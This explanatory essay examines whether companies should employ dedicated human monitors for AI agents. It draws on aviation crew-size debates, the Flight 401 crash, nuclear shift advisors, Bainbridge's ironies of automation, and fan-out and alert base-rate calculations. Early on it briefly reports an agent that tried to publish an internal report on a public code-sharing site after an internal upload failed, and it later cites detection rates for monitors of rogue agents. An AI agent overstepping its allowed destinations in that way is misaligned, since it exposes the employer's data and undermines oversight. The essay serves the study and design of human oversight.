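# Dedicated human monitors of automated AI agents: roles, workload and complacency

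## What a dedicated monitor does and why AI agents raise the question

A dedicated monitor is a person whose only job is to watch automated systems at work and step in when they go wrong. Such jobs existed long before AI agents. Hospitals employ people to watch heart monitors, and airliners once carried a flight engineer. A pilot recalls in AVweb's *Flying With Hal* that pilots and their union fought to keep the flight engineer on board in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Companies now face the choice of whether to employ monitors for AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that carry out multi-step tasks by acting on software, data or equipment. The consultancy McKinsey finds agents in wide use at 40% of companies with revenue of $1 billion or more, up from 27% a year earlier (Clark, 2026, *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?*). The person who sets an agent to work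 usually has to check it too. It is an open question whether a separate person with no other duties would check it better.

A dedicated monitor might be responsible for 40 agents, some editing a company's code, some answering its customers and a few moving money between accounts. Colleagues elsewhere assign the agents' tasks and want the results, while the monitor has no task except to watch for trouble, which can look ordinary. Anthropic's article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Software blocked the attempt. A human monitor would have had to notice the one odd step, see why the destination mattered and stop the agent before the upload went through, all while 39 other agents were running.

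A monitor's span is the number of agents they watch at once, and a dense deployment is a workplace where many agents act at the same time for each responsible person. A span of 40 is high but conceivable. One scenario in McKinsey's *Banking's agentic AI opportunity* has about 20 agents for every human in a bank, and Microsoft's *AI at work* advises managers to start thinking about a "human-agent ratio". Whether one person could cover 40 agents depends on how often each agent needs attention and for how long.

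### Who else checks an agent

A dedicated monitor would join a workplace that already has other checks, and each of them sees something different.

| Role | What it sees | When | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated monitor: a person assigned only to watch and intervene | The live activity of many agents, mostly as summaries and alerts | While the agents work | Any agent in the span, if the employer has granted the authority |
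| User-overseer: a person who uses an agent for their own work and also approves or checks its actions | The plans, requests and results of their own agents, and the purpose behind the task | When the agent asks, or when the user happens to look | The action awaiting approval, or their own agent |
| Reviewer of finished work | The completed code, letter or report, perhaps with a log | After the agent has finished | Release of the output, but no action that the agent has already taken |
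| Automated monitor: software, often another AI model, that checks actions and blocks or flags some | Each action that passes through it, with whatever context its designers supply | Usually just before the action | Single actions that it classes as dangerous |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automated monitor called auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a two-stage classifier that reads the session record and decides whether dangerous commands can run. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. GetVocal's Control Center, a customer-service product, lets human supervisors follow conversations live, approve an agent's requests and take over from it (Smart Customer Service, *GetVocal Introduces Control Center*).

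The common labels for human oversight do not specify who should do the watching. A panel reported in Mondaq's *Keeping AI Agents From Going Rogue* distinguished a human "in the loop", who shares in decisions and can redirect the agent, from a human "on the loop", who supervises a repeated task and steps in when needed. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, has four levels, from a human who approves every action to one who only observes. Both schemes describe how often a person intervenes, but not whether that person has other work to do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by separating a "task layer", where people and AI do the work, from an "oversight layer" that watches it. But it treats these as roles, and one person may fill both, whereas proponents of a dedicated monitor want two people.

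### Where the usual arrangement comes under strain

Agents produce plans, commands and messages faster than anyone can read them. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the result "oversight saturation": people scrutinize the output less as its volume grows, while the approval process continues unchanged. More agents mean more to read, and when agents hand work to one another, the reasons for a single decision may be spread across several logs. Brian Elliott, a former Google and Slack executive who manages two or three agents, told Clark he had heard people say that engineers should run ten at once.

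Many failures give no visible sign, so reading faster would not be enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

Users also have their own goal to pursue, and every careful check delays it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that users must pursue that goal while also granting permissions, judging accuracy and foreseeing side effects. Anthropic's usage figures are consistent with this but do not prove it. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests to run individual commands but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. They may read the plans because a plan directly affects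 whether they will get what they asked for. Anthropic also acknowledges that most individual commands are harmless, so the high approval rate is partly justified.

A dedicated monitor would remove the competing task. The speed, the volume and the silent failures would all remain.

### Fading attention and misplaced trust

Research on people who supervise machines has a vocabulary that recurs in every setting. Vigilance decrement is the fall in detection, or the slowing of responses, as time spent watching goes on: a monitor who queries a strange bank transfer within seconds at nine o'clock misses a similar one at eleven. Automation complacency means checking a system less than its risks warrant because it has usually been right. A monitor who no longer opens the records of a refund agent, since its last 500 refunds were correct, has become complacent. Automation bias is accepting a machine's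 output, or missing a problem it did not report, in place of checking for oneself, as when an agent announces that all tests passed and nobody looks at which tests it ran. (Usage varies. IMDA applies "automation bias" to over-trust in a system that has performed reliably, which covers much of what is here called complacency.)

Approval fatigue mainly affects the user-overseer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as the point where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". For example, a developer who has approved 60 harmless file edits might also approve a request that deletes a database. All of these problems reduce situation awareness, which is knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what is likely to happen next. A monitor with situation awareness would know, for instance, that an agent is halfway through moving customer records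 and that stopping it now would leave two incomplete copies.

Fading attention and misplaced trust can lead a monitor to miss the same error, but for different reasons. A tired monitor tries to check the agent's work and fails to notice the error. A complacent monitor may be fully alert but has concluded, perhaps unconsciously, that checking is a waste of time. Rest should help a tired monitor, but a complacent one needs evidence that the agent does fail, because rest does little to change their opinion of it.

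Studies often cannot separate fatigue from learned expectation. In an experiment commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission request had been replaced with a plainly dangerous command. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers may have been getting tired, or they may have learned from the harmless requests to expect another. Shorter sessions would address only the fatigue, so a company that wanted to improve on the 5% would need to know which explanation was right.

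The writer Michael Hallsworth argues in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that the exhaustion of checking too much material and the passivity of having too little to do call for almost opposite responses. Cutting the number of agents a monitor oversees from 40 to 10 relieves the exhaustion but may bring on the passivity. Hallsworth adds that the same person can suffer both on the same day.

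### The proposal and the objections to it

The strongest case for a dedicated monitor rests on the monitor's independence as much as on their free attention. Mitchell and colleagues include this "role separation" among their remedies because an overseer who benefits from approving an agent's output has a structural incentive not to intervene. Gaube and colleagues hold that organisations have to designate and train people for oversight because it does not arise incidentally.

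Designation also settles who is responsible. In a 2025 survey of 2,025 office workers by the software company Asana, a third did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability*. "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running," says Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*. The article adds that the named owner must be able to suspend the workflow. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva says that the person must also be able to press the red button without penalty, or no one will press it. This protection matters in practice for a monitor of 40 agents, because most interventions will annoy a colleague and some will prove unnecessary.

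These people support parts of the proposal, but few of them want someone to watch screens all day. A named owner can check in once a week. Companies also differ in how they assign supervision. *O cargo que nasce para vigiar os erros dos agentes de IA* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reports new jobs supervising agents' limits, actions and errors, but also managers who take on this supervision as an extra duty. Microsoft has promoted nearly the opposite of a separate role. Its executive Jared Spataro wrote in 2025 that every worker would become an "agent boss" who builds, delegates to and manages agents. Anthropic leaves most routine checking to software. In its experiment, the testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%, though the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

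Cost is the most immediate objection to a dedicated monitor. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that effective oversight can undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work alone. Assigning more agents to each monitor lowers the salary cost per agent, but it also reduces the attention each agent gets, which is what the monitor was hired to provide.

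The second objection is vigilance decrement, the decline in attention over time during monitoring. Gaube and colleagues describe people as poorly suited to long passive monitoring, and a dedicated monitor does little else. A user who checks an agent's work intermittently at least switches between activities.

Complacency, the third objection, gets worse as agents get better. Each month without a serious error makes checking seem less necessary to the monitor. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who supervise automated work stop exercising the skills they need to judge it. Their argument concerns users, but it seems to apply more strongly to a monitor who never does the underlying work. Hallsworth cites a paper which finds that the more accurate an AI system becomes, the more it costs to pay someone to supervise it properly.

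These objections do not rule out a dedicated monitor on their own, since users who oversee agents themselves also spend time on it, get tired and grow trusting. The objections matter to the extent that they apply more strongly to a dedicated monitor than to the arrangement the monitor would replace or supplement.

### What would count as improvement

A dedicated monitor improves oversight if the same deployment stops more real problems in time with the monitor than without one, at an acceptable cost and with an acceptable number of false alarms. Gaube and colleagues likewise judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Monitors' activity and confidence are poor measures of oversight, since the 36 people in *Looks Fine to Me* were busy and confident but often wrong.

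The hit rate is the share of real problems that the monitor detects. A false alarm is an alert or intervention where nothing was wrong. Prevalence is the share of watched events that are real problems. When prevalence is low, most interruptions will be of good work, even if the monitor is careful. Suppose 40 agents take a total of 2,000 actions an hour, and two of those actions are harmful. A monitor who detects half of the harmful actions and wrongly queries 1% of the rest will stop one real problem an hour and interrupt about 20 sound actions. That many interruptions might be acceptable for payments but would be far too many for edits to draft documents. Because real problems are so rare, employers and researchers often test monitors with planted errors, which are faults inserted on purpose.

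A monitor also has to detect problems early enough to prevent harm. Spotting a fraudulent payment a minute after it clears counts as a correct detection, but it is too late to stop the payment.

The comparison with the same deployment is the hardest part of the test to satisfy, because that deployment may already have an automated monitor. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught six of those. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The testers were user-overseers with a coding task to finish, in a test environment where nothing of their own was at stake, so a dedicated monitor might do a good deal better. But the monitor's value would still lie in catching problems that the software misses, and those may be hard for people to see as well.

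A count of the errors a monitor catches can overstate how much the monitor adds. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other. Similarly, users who know that somebody else is watching their agents may read approval requests less carefully, and the monitor would then catch errors that the users used to catch themselves.

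## The case for an extra crew member in cockpits and nuclear control rooms

Airlines, manufacturers and pilots' unions argued for about half a century over how many people an airliner's cockpit needs. Much of the dispute concerned the flight engineer, a third crew member who looked after the engines and other systems while two pilots flew the aircraft. Flight engineers had their own controls to operate and tasks to finish, so they were not dedicated monitors. But the unions defended the post partly by arguing that an extra person notices what busy colleagues miss, which is also a main argument for having a dedicated human monitor for AI agents.

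### What the flight engineer did

*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the flight engineer's job to 1933, when Pan American began carrying a mechanic on some aircraft to make repairs in the air or at remote airfields. By 1935 its flying boats had a formal station for a flight engineer. The duties came to include controlling engine power and monitoring fuel consumption. Airlines told a hearing in 1947 that domestic flights no longer needed any of this work, but in 1948 federal regulators required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds.

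On many aircraft the engineer sat facing the side of the cockpit, at a panel the pilots could not operate from their seats. Removing the engineer meant moving or automating what was on it. Douglas did this on the DC-9, a twin-engine jet that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified for two pilots in 1965. Its designers put the flight controls within reach of either pilot and the indicators within view, and they simplified other systems. In the same year the FAA dropped the weight rule and began to judge crew size by workload, taking account of the number, urgency and complexity of the procedures a crew had to carry out.

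By 1980 Douglas had a new version, the DC-9-80, with ten cockpit changes that the FAA thought would lighten the pilots' work. Nine of them eliminated a task. The tenth merged the autopilot, the automatic throttle and related equipment into one digital system, which the pilots still had to monitor. Boeing went further with its planned 757 and 767, claiming that automatic equipment would run the aircraft's systems and judge their condition more reliably than a third crew member could. This would automate the part of the flight engineer's job that most resembles a dedicated monitor's.

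### The unions' case

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) and the Flight Engineers' International Association argued that a third crew member added a margin of safety. Most defenders of the three-person crew did not claim that two pilots were unsafe. The unions said two pilots could handle an ordinary flight, but common and unpredictable events could use up all of their attention at once. In *Aviation's Safeguard*, ALPA recalls wanting an "additional set of eyes, ears, and hands" on the Boeing 737 in case a pilot fell ill or the workload rose suddenly, as it does when an instrument fails or the crew abandons a landing.

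The unions also wanted a third crew member to check the pilots' work and point out errors before they led to an accident. They expected this to matter more as cockpit systems grew more complex. The third crew member could also deal with cabin crew and maintenance staff so that they didn't interrupt the pilots.

Regulations required pilots to look out for other aircraft even under radar control. ALPA called the air traffic environment "hostile" and wanted a third crew member to help watch during departures and landings. In a 1969 trial by United Air Lines and ALPA on the 737, the third crew member spotted more traffic and more missed procedures than either pilot did. McLucas and colleagues discounted the trial because everyone in the cockpit had a stake in the result. They then looked at near-collisions reported by three-person crews who had noticed the other aircraft in time to evade it.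 The third person had seen it first in 37% of these cases. Three equally good lookouts would each be first about a third of the time, so the third person seems to have done about as well as the pilots despite a poorer view. The figure doesn't show how many collisions the third person prevented, since a pilot might have seen the same aircraft a second later.

The unions also distrusted the automation. FAA rules let an airline dispatch an aircraft with certain equipment out of order, and pilots complained that this equipment could include the systems that had justified a crew of two. Still, ALPA conceded that a third crew member might one day become unnecessary.

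For some years, whether the Boeing 737 flew with a third crew member depended on the airline. The FAA certified the aircraft for two pilots in 1967, though ALPA recalls that Boeing at first required three, partly because of union policy. Federal arbitrators then required a third crew member on United's 737s for the length of a union contract, after finding that the extra person would add to safety while the aircraft was new. In 1971 an arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly the 737 with two because its routes had light traffic and fair weather. Another arbitrator ruled in 1973 that Wien should use three because its conditions were more like United's. By 1979 only United and Western still flew the 737 with three.

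### The manufacturers' and airlines' reply

Airlines had a financial reason to prefer a crew of two, because a third member meant another salary on every flight. McLucas and colleagues put no figure on the saving. They accepted that the airlines and the unions both had money at stake, since the unions were protecting jobs, but rejected the idea that either was arguing only from self-interest. Unnecessary wages could ruin an airline and put its pilots out of work, while accidents caused by too small a crew would frighten off passengers.

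Manufacturers and airlines told the Task Force that two-pilot jets, which had flown in the United States since the mid-1960s, had a good safety record. They said a third person with little to do grows bored and complacent and starts conversations that distract the pilots. They also argued that two people coordinate more closely and check each other better than three do. If calls from the cabin interrupted the pilots, they said, the airline could restrict them.

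They answered the argument about incapacity by saying that a sick flight engineer is a problem too, because a pilot may have to leave the controls to help. McLucas and colleagues counted 59 cases from 1971 to 1980 in which a US airline crew member became incapacitated in flight. Three-person crews had 49 of these cases, and their rate per departure was 2.4 times that of two-person crews. Some of that gap is inevitable, because a larger crew has more people who can fall ill. No known case on a certified US airline route had led to a fatal accident.

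### What the Task Force found

President Reagan appointed the Task Force in March 1981, after an agreement with ALPA averted a walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. Its chairman, John McLucas, was a former head of the FAA, and the other two members came from NASA and the Air Force. They had 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and the jets that would follow it, and whether the FAA had certified the aircraft properly. Their job was mainly to judge whether two people were enough, which is a different question from whether a third would catch more errors.

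They held ten days of hearings, rode in cockpits and had specialists analyse accident and near-collision records. The specialists compiled records of 230 accidents to scheduled US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. In 74 of them, National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor. The specialists also compared near-collisions reported from 1975 to 1980.

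| Measure | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| Reported near-collisions per million departures | 15.09 | 25.17 |
| Reported near-collisions per million flight hours | 16.02 | 15.19 |

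The only statistically significant difference in accident rates is that two-person crews had fewer accidents of all kinds per departure. Most of that difference came from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747, which carried a crew of three, and a lookout could have done little to prevent those injuries. Three-person crews also flew longer trips. The rates imply an average of about 1.8 hours per departure, against 0.9 for two-person crews, which is why three-person crews have a higher rate of crew-related accidents per departure but a lower rate per hour. The accident files could not show whether crew size affected safety either, because investigators had never considered it as a cause.

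Others had drawn firmer conclusions from similar data. Boeing claimed that two-person crews had the better safety record worldwide. McLucas and colleagues accepted Boeing's figures but not the conclusion it drew from them, because in many accidents another crew member would have had no time to act or nothing to add. An FAA study had also found a lower accident rate for two-person crews. When the Task Force applied the FAA's own criteria consistently, it excluded 50 more accidents, and the two-person crews' advantage disappeared.

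One set of records did support having a third crew member. It came from a voluntary NASA system through which pilots and controllers reported hazards and their own mistakes. Two-person crews submitted more reports of straying from their assigned altitude, relative to their number of flights, and more reports of problems caused by distractions. McLucas and colleagues reproduced both patterns but gave them little weight. Nobody had verified the reports, crew size often had to be guessed from the narrative, and accident and violation rates showed no matching difference.

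The lack of a matching difference in accidents is a weak reason to dismiss the altitude reports. Straying from an altitude is the kind of error that another person should catch, and accidents are too rare to reveal a modest benefit. Two-person crews had made about 19 million departures by 1981, which at 1.46 crew-related accidents per million would have produced about 28 accidents. A third person who prevented one in ten would have avoided about three, a difference that chance could easily hide.

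Some evidence about cross-checking was also discouraging. The NTSB had studied 17 accidents during approach and landing, 12 of them with three-person crews. The third person had warned the pilot about a departure from the flight path in only two of those 12. But the study covered only accidents, so it left out any flights on which a warning had prevented one.

The workload studies tested whether two pilots could manage but did not test whether three would do better. Douglas counted and timed each pilot's required actions, but admitted that this method left out mental effort. Pilots from Douglas and the FAA then flew the DC-9-80 on realistic airline routes for three days at a time, with simulated equipment failures and crew incapacitation, and rated their workload. They all agreed that two people could fly it safely. ALPA reviewed their daily logs and pointed out that the pilots had recorded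 numerous errors even though the workload never became high.

The unions wanted each new aircraft tested with both crew sizes. McLucas and colleagues rejected this, arguing that training, procedures and personalities vary so much that no practical experiment could isolate the effect of crew size.

McLucas and colleagues saw distractions in crews of both sizes and told airlines to remove the causes. They did not find that a third person distracts the other two, although manufacturers and airlines argued that one does. They did conclude that larger crews are harder to coordinate, and they knew of some mishaps that the third person seemed to have contributed to and others that the third person had apparently helped prevent.

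They concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify adding a third. The records give good reason to permit two-person crews, but they are much weaker evidence that the third person caught nothing, because the comparison most relevant to everyday errors suggested that the third person did catch some.

### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

The Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 accident on 29 December 1972 showed that a cockpit can be full and still have nobody watching the altitude. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973) reconstructs it from the flight recorders. The plane was approaching Miami at night when the green light that confirms the nose wheel is down and locked failed to come on. The crew abandoned the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and engaged the autopilot. Four people were in the cockpit: the captain,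 the first officer, the second officer (who served as flight engineer) and an airline maintenance specialist in a spare seat.

All four became absorbed in the light, in which both bulbs had burned out. The first officer struggled with its jammed lens while the captain helped and gave orders. The second officer climbed down into an equipment bay to look at the wheel, and the specialist later followed. Meanwhile, slight pressure on a control column had probably switched off the part of the autopilot that held the altitude, and the aircraft began to sink after the pilots reduced power. At 23:40:38 a half-second chime warned that the aircraft was 250 feet from its selected altitude, but nobody mentioned it. Almost a minute and a half later the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude," and seven seconds after that the aircraft hit the Everglades. The crash killed 101 people, including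 two who died of their injuries more than a week afterwards.

The NTSB found that the captain had failed to ensure that a pilot monitored the aircraft at all times, as company training required. The FAA's summary of the accident, *Lockheed Model L-1011*, cites an "improper division of duties". Growing trust in automation may have made the lapse easier. Pilots told investigators that crews depended on the autopilot more than its designers had anticipated.

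The extra people did not help because they all turned their attention to the same problem. An additional person improves monitoring only by staying out of whatever has absorbed everyone else. This supports having a dedicated monitor, whose job does not include helping with repairs.

About half a minute before the crash, an air traffic controller noticed that the radar display showed Flight 401 at 900 feet. The controller knew that the display could show wrong altitudes for up to three sweeps, so asked only how things were coming along. The crew replied that they would like to turn back to the airport, which sounded reassuring, and the controller had five other flights to handle. No procedure required controllers to warn crews that they were too close to the ground.

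A monitor of AI agents would be more like this controller than a flight engineer, because the monitor would also have several operations to watch, an indicator that is sometimes wrong, and no direct view of what people elsewhere are doing. If the controller had asked about the altitude itself, the crew might have had time to pull up. The NTSB recommended that the FAA consider procedures for controllers who notice a marked deviation.

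### Monitoring as the job of one pilot

While one pilot flies, airlines now assign the other to monitor, and they call that pilot the "pilot monitoring" instead of the "pilot not flying". Eastern already expected one pilot to monitor at all times before the name changed, but on Flight 401 the captain never settled which pilot would do it.

ALPA, which opposes single-pilot airliners, describes the pilot monitoring as someone who watches the other pilot for errors or declining mental ability and can quickly take control if that pilot collapses. The two sit side by side, so they can pick up nods and gestures as well as words. The pilot monitoring usually has other work too, such as the radio and checklists. Assigning someone to monitor also does not stop their attention from lapsing, a problem researchers have studied in laboratory experiments.

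NASA's Langley Research Center and the FAA used a simulator study of 36 pilots to examine what the second pilot contributes. Some flew in two-person crews, some in reduced crews, where one pilot is away from the controls for part of the flight, and some alone. The Flight Safety Foundation describes the study as a baseline for judging new forms of automation. ALPA, citing research on the same comparison, reports that two-person crews kept to the flight path better than reduced crews or single pilots. It adds that safety fell as workload rose, particularly when something had gone wrong.

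That result is plausible, although ALPA has an interest in it. It is hard to apply to dedicated monitors because a pilot who flies alone loses help with the radio and checklist as well as someone to notice mistakes. The benefit of a second pilot therefore cannot all come from monitoring.

### The shift technical advisor

Nuclear regulators created a role that was closer to a dedicated monitor. In March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island, a power plant in Pennsylvania, misread the state of a reactor and cut back its emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded by calling for a shift technical advisor at each plant, an engineer who would interpret the instruments and give the operators an independent view of what the reactor was doing while they managed its valves and pumps.

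The NRC chose the advisor as a short-term way to bring this expertise into the control room, and it let plants propose alternatives. NRC's *Issue 175* records that the agency later encouraged plants, in a 1986 letter, to merge the advisor's post with that of a senior reactor operator, who holds a licence and supervises work in the control room.

An advisor who is also a licensed operator knows the plant from working on it and has the authority to act, while a separate advisor may have to persuade someone else. But merging the two roles gives up much of the independence that was the reason for having an advisor. In an emergency, when a detached view matters most, the same person may also have to direct the response. The 1986 letter suggests that the NRC cared more about having an engineer's knowledge on each shift than about having a person with no other duties, but it was a staffing decision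 and doesn't show how many errors separate advisors had caught.

### Which arguments apply to AI agents

The workload argument applies only in part to AI agents. A flight engineer relieved the pilots by doing some of their work, such as managing fuel, whereas a dedicated monitor takes over only the checking. A monitor could handle some of the approval requests that interrupt and overload users, but will not help much if users are overloaded because they have too many agents to direct.

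An extra person is more clearly useful as cover for an absent colleague. Agents can keep working after their user has gone home, and a monitor who can stop them provides some of the protection that a third crew member offered when a pilot fell ill. Stopping an agent is usually easier than landing an aircraft, but a half-finished payment or database change can still need someone who understands the task.

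Automation threatens the monitor's job more directly than it threatened the flight engineer's. Douglas and Boeing had to replace a collection of duties, but a dedicated monitor has only one, and software such as Anthropic's auto mode already performs some of it. Pilots complained about dispatching aircraft with equipment out of order, and a company that relies on an automated monitor in place of a person similarly needs to decide what its agents may do when that software is unavailable.

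Every aircraft had its own engineer, who knew where the flight was going, could hear the pilots talking and had controls within reach. Someone watching 40 agents may know little about what each user wanted. If they also lack the authority to stop an agent, they can only send a message and wait, much as the Miami controller did.

Engineers also had a stronger reason to stay alert than a monitor of agents does, because a mistake that killed the pilots would probably kill the engineer too. A monitor of agents risks a reprimand or perhaps dismissal. However, a monitor who does not need the task to succeed should find it easier to interrupt than those aboard Flight 401, who all wanted the light fixed so that they could land.

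The arbitrators' rulings on the 737 allowed for a third crew member while an aircraft was new and where traffic or weather made flying harder. By the same reasoning, a company might assign a monitor to a new agent that can move money but not to a well-tested agent that sorts documents. The company would need evidence about errors before it withdrew a monitor, since a few months without reported errors can also mean that nobody was checking.

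The Task Force's objection to a controlled experiment is much weaker for agents than it was for aircraft. A company can record an agent's session, plant an error in it and show the same session to many users, some alone and others with a dedicated monitor. People will still differ in skill, and a recording cannot respond to what they do, but the company can repeat the test until it has enough caught and missed errors to compare the two groups.

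## How many agents one person can watch, and at what cost

Before a company can test a dedicated monitor, it has to decide how many agents to assign them. It can calculate an upper limit from how often each agent needs attention and how long each intervention takes. But the calculation assumes that the monitor is still alert and knows what to do, and according to a well-known argument from the 1980s, automation undermines both.

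### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about process plants where computers had taken over routine control. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who in practice has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching, and automation deprives them of the practice they need to take over.

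Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments, says that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm therefore has to detect problems. But then somebody must notice when the alarm fails, and operators stop checking equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

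Taking over is also hard because skills fade without use, and people learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their turn at the controls to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm has to take over without that preparation, when something has already gone wrong.

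Bainbridge's most serious objection is that companies install a computer because it makes some decisions better than people do, and then ask a person to check those decisions. The person cannot follow the computer's reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that if human judgement was inadequate, the monitor has "an impossible task".

That conclusion is too strong for AI agents. A monitor who could not write the code an agent produces may still see that an internal report should not go on a public website. Bainbridge also considered automatic shutdown the straightforward answer wherever shutting down is simple and cheap, as it often is for agents.

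The worry that monitors will lose their skills applies more directly. Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, points out that the people who now supervise agents did the work themselves until recently, so any loss of skill has yet to show. Bainbridge recommended a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or practice on a simulator, and thought the most reliable systems might need the most operator training. Employers could therefore have to pay for training and practice as well as the hours a monitor spends watching reliable agents.

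Bainbridge also noted that frequent alarms keep operators in practice. Someone watching 40 agents may get many more alerts than someone watching one, which helps with boredom and fading skills, but they may not be able to keep up.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers have a formula for the number of machines that one person can handle. The computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called this number fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and on the effort of each interaction, which in the simplest case is the time it takes:

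fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

An agent that works alone for 38 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention takes up 2/40, or 5%, of a person's time. One person could therefore handle 20 such agents if no two ever needed help at the same time.

Interaction time tends to grow with the number of machines. Olsen and Goodrich divide each interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots, and understanding takes longer when the person has been busy with many others. They suspect that regaining context limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are. Software can send the person to whichever robot seems to need help most, but it may choose badly. For example, software that directs a security guard to the camera with the most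 movement may select cameras showing trees on a windy night.

The engineers Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting before anyone attends to it:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone waits either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator has lost situation awareness and does not know that it needs help. If the agent in the earlier example waits four minutes on average before each intervention, fan-out falls from 20 to 38/6 + 1, or about seven.

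Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays with 12 people, most of them students or military personnel, who each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions. Interactions averaged 81.5 seconds, and waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds. When operators did not realise that a drone needed attention, the delay averaged 264 seconds. Including the waits reduced the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software that helped the operators.

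The smallest cut came with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds, which is close to how a monitor of agents might work. The software that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes did worst. Operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but the long delays suggest that intervention time alone is not enough to estimate how many agents one person can watch.

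*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) tested the two most common fan-out models and found that both overestimated how many robots people could handle. The paper distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long the person thinks it can. The wider the gap between the two, the further the number of robots a person can actually handle falls below the predicted number. A monitor who misjudges an agent will either interrupt it needlessly or leave it alone for too long.

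Fan-out has another weakness as a measure for preventing harm, because it defines neglect time by performance. Olsen and Goodrich mention a robot that is moving quickly toward its target but into a dead end. An agent that is quickly emailing customer records to the wrong company also appears to be performing well, so a monitor needs some other signal that the agent requires attention.

### A worked example with 40 agents

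Suppose the signal is an automated alert. The following numbers are invented. Forty agents take 30 actions an hour each, and one action in 1,000 is harmful. The alert catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Software holds each flagged action until the monitor decides, which takes two minutes on average.

The agents take 1,200 actions an hour, of which 1.2 are harmful. The alert flags 90% of the harmful actions (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08) and 1% of the harmless ones (0.01 × 1,198.8 = 11.99). The monitor therefore gets about 13 alerts an hour, and only about 8% of them are for harmful actions.

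Most alerts are false because real problems are so rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes the same problem, known as the base-rate fallacy, in computer security. In one large operation, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

Published detection rates can mislead for this reason. In *StepShield*, a test of monitors that detect rogue agents, the best monitor caught 95.4% of rogue behaviour and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the rest. *StepShield* (2026) calculates that about 60% of that monitor's alerts would be real if 8.1% of cases were rogue, as in the test. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful, the same detection rates would mean that fewer than 2% of alerts were real. Forty agents would then produce about 68 alerts an hour, more than twice as many as one person could handle at two minutes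 each.

To find how long an alert waits, let λ be the number of alerts per hour and μ the number the monitor can handle per hour, which is 30 at two minutes each. If alerts arrive at random, handling times vary randomly around the average and one person takes the alerts in order, standard queueing theory gives

average time from alert to decision = 1 / (μ − λ)

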